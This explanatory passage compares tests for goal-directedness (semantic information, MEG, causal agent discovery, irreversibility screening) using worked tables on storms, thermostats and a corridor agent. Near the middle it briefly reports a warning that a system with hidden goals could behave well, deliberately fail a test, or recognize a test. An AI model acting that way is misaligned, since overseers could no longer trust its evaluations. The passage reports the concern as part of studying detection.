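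Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations and knows which one contains food, which is log2(5), or 2.32 bits, of information. The agent can eat from one location away, so it doesn't matter whether the food is in location 2, 3 or 4. Scrambling the distinction between those three doesn't harm the agent, and the remaining 1.37 bits are its semantic information. Scrambling all 2.32 bits raises the entropy of the agent's state by 22.1 bits after five steps, mostly because the agent sometimes starves.

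A bit of such knowledge can require as little as 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If a system uses that bit to identify which of two places holds a hamburger with a million joules of energy, losing it reduces the energy the system obtains by half a million joules on average. The information that matters most to a goal can thus account for a negligible part of a system's physical entropy production. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider using entropy production to measure how well a system persists, but note that it need not be clearly related to the system's ability to maintain itself.

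The result depends on which surroundings the experimenter allows. The hurricanes survive the swap because their new surroundings are also warm ocean. If the swap could put them over cold land, they would dissipate, and their position over the ocean would count as semantic information. The result also depends on the time scale, since a bird can survive an hour in the wrong forest.

The theory also covers only one goal, persistence. A homing torpedo uses information about its target to destroy itself, so scrambling that information would prolong its existence. The torpedo's semantic information would therefore have negative value, like that of a bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. A program that answers questions may keep running whether its answers are right or wrong. If so, the information behind them has no value on this measure.

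### Finding agents in unlabelled data

All of these tests require the boundary between the system and its surroundings to be chosen in advance. An informal proposal for unsupervised agent discovery describes a program that looks for this boundary in unlabelled data recorded over time. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, then checks whether each group has a Markov blanket, a set of inputs and outputs that carries all the influence between the inside of the group and everything else. Real boundaries are imperfect, so the check allows a small amount of influence to bypass the blanket. If the groups fail, the program tries again with fewer, larger ones.

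On simulated data from simple controllers, the program found boundaries but made mistakes. It merged agents that interacted closely, misclassified variables that rarely changed, and grouped several solar panels that responded to sunlight in the same way as a single agent. Such a boundary is not evidence of a goal, since a rock could also have a boundary. The proposal is to infer goals afterwards from each group's inputs and outputs, but the program does not yet do this.

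Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching instead for the boundary and time scale that give the most semantic information. This would find self-maintaining systems, not just separate ones. But 20 variables can be divided into a system and its surroundings in about a million ways, and the experimenter would need to know how scrambling affects each division.

### The same four cases

The table applies irreversibility and three of the tests to the same systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and fixed policies, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss hurricanes. The other entries follow from the definitions.

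| Case | Statistical irreversibility | MEG | Discovering Agents | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Zero at equilibrium | Positive if its movements count as choices | Not an agent | Almost none |
| Thermostat | Positive for temperature and heater together; can be zero for the heater alone | Positive, with the set temperature as the goal | An agent only together with its designers | Almost none, since the device lasts whether or not it reads the room correctly |
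| Storm | Positive | No obvious choices or goal to test | Not an agent | Little, if it stays over warm ocean |
| Corridor agent | Zero without resets | 0.36 nats per decision for cell 5 | An agent only together with its training | None, unless reaching cell 5 keeps it running |
| What the test needs | A recording of the right variables | A candidate goal or class of goals, and access to the environment | A causal model, power to change the effects of actions, and time for the system to adapt | A boundary, a time scale and a way to scramble information |

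Irreversibility is the only test that classifies the storm as goal-directed, and it misses the corridor agent. MEG detects the corridor agent and excludes the storm, but it may also classify the ball as goal-directed. The two causal tests exclude both the ball and the storm, but they require much more demanding experiments.

Those experiments are easier on software than on animals because an experimenter can copy a program, restore it to an earlier state and run it in altered surroundings, though retraining a large model for every change would still be expensive. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with hidden goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that served its purposes. Changing its surroundings doesn't solve this if the system can recognize the change as a test.

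### Irreversibility as a first screen

Since irreversibility needs only a recording, it might still be useful for deciding which systems deserve an expensive test. Nobody appears to have measured its error rates for this purpose, but it is possible to work out what they would have to be. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 systems are goal-directed:

| Goal-directed systems flagged | Other systems flagged | Systems left to test | Goal-directed systems missed |
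|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 198 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,080 | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 5,040 | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 1,040 | 50 |

Even in the second row, only 1 in 12 flagged systems is goal-directed. That is acceptable for a screen, because the expensive test will rule out the others. Misses are more serious because nobody looks at those systems again. In the second row, the screen saves 8,920 expensive tests but misses ten goal-directed systems, so it is worthwhile only if missing one does less harm than the cost of 892 tests. In the last row, the limit is about 179 tests.

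The number of systems without goals that the screen flags depends on how many of them are irreversible. An analyst can set the threshold so that only 5% of reversible systems exceed it by chance. But storms, pumps and programs that repeat a fixed cycle are irreversible, and with enough data the screen flags nearly all of them. If half of the 9,900 systems without goals are irreversible, the screen flags about 5,200 in total. It might rule out hardly any computer programs, because most run through their steps in a fixed order.

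A screen would consistently miss regulators with only one recorded Gaussian variable, and agents that behave like the one in the corridor. To show with 95% confidence that the screen misses fewer than 1% of goal-directed systems, an experimenter would have to test it on about 300 known examples without a miss. Those examples would also have to resemble the systems it will screen, which is hard to ensure when the aim is to find unfamiliar agents.

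A screen could also measure how narrowly a system's states are concentrated, which doesn't require a candidate goal either. The entropy of the corridor agent's position is 0.39 nats, compared with 1.61 for the random walker, so this measure would flag the agent that the irreversibility test misses. It would also flag the ball in a bowl. Flagging systems that pass either test would reduce the misses but leave more systems to examine. Requiring both would exclude the ball but miss the corridor agent again.
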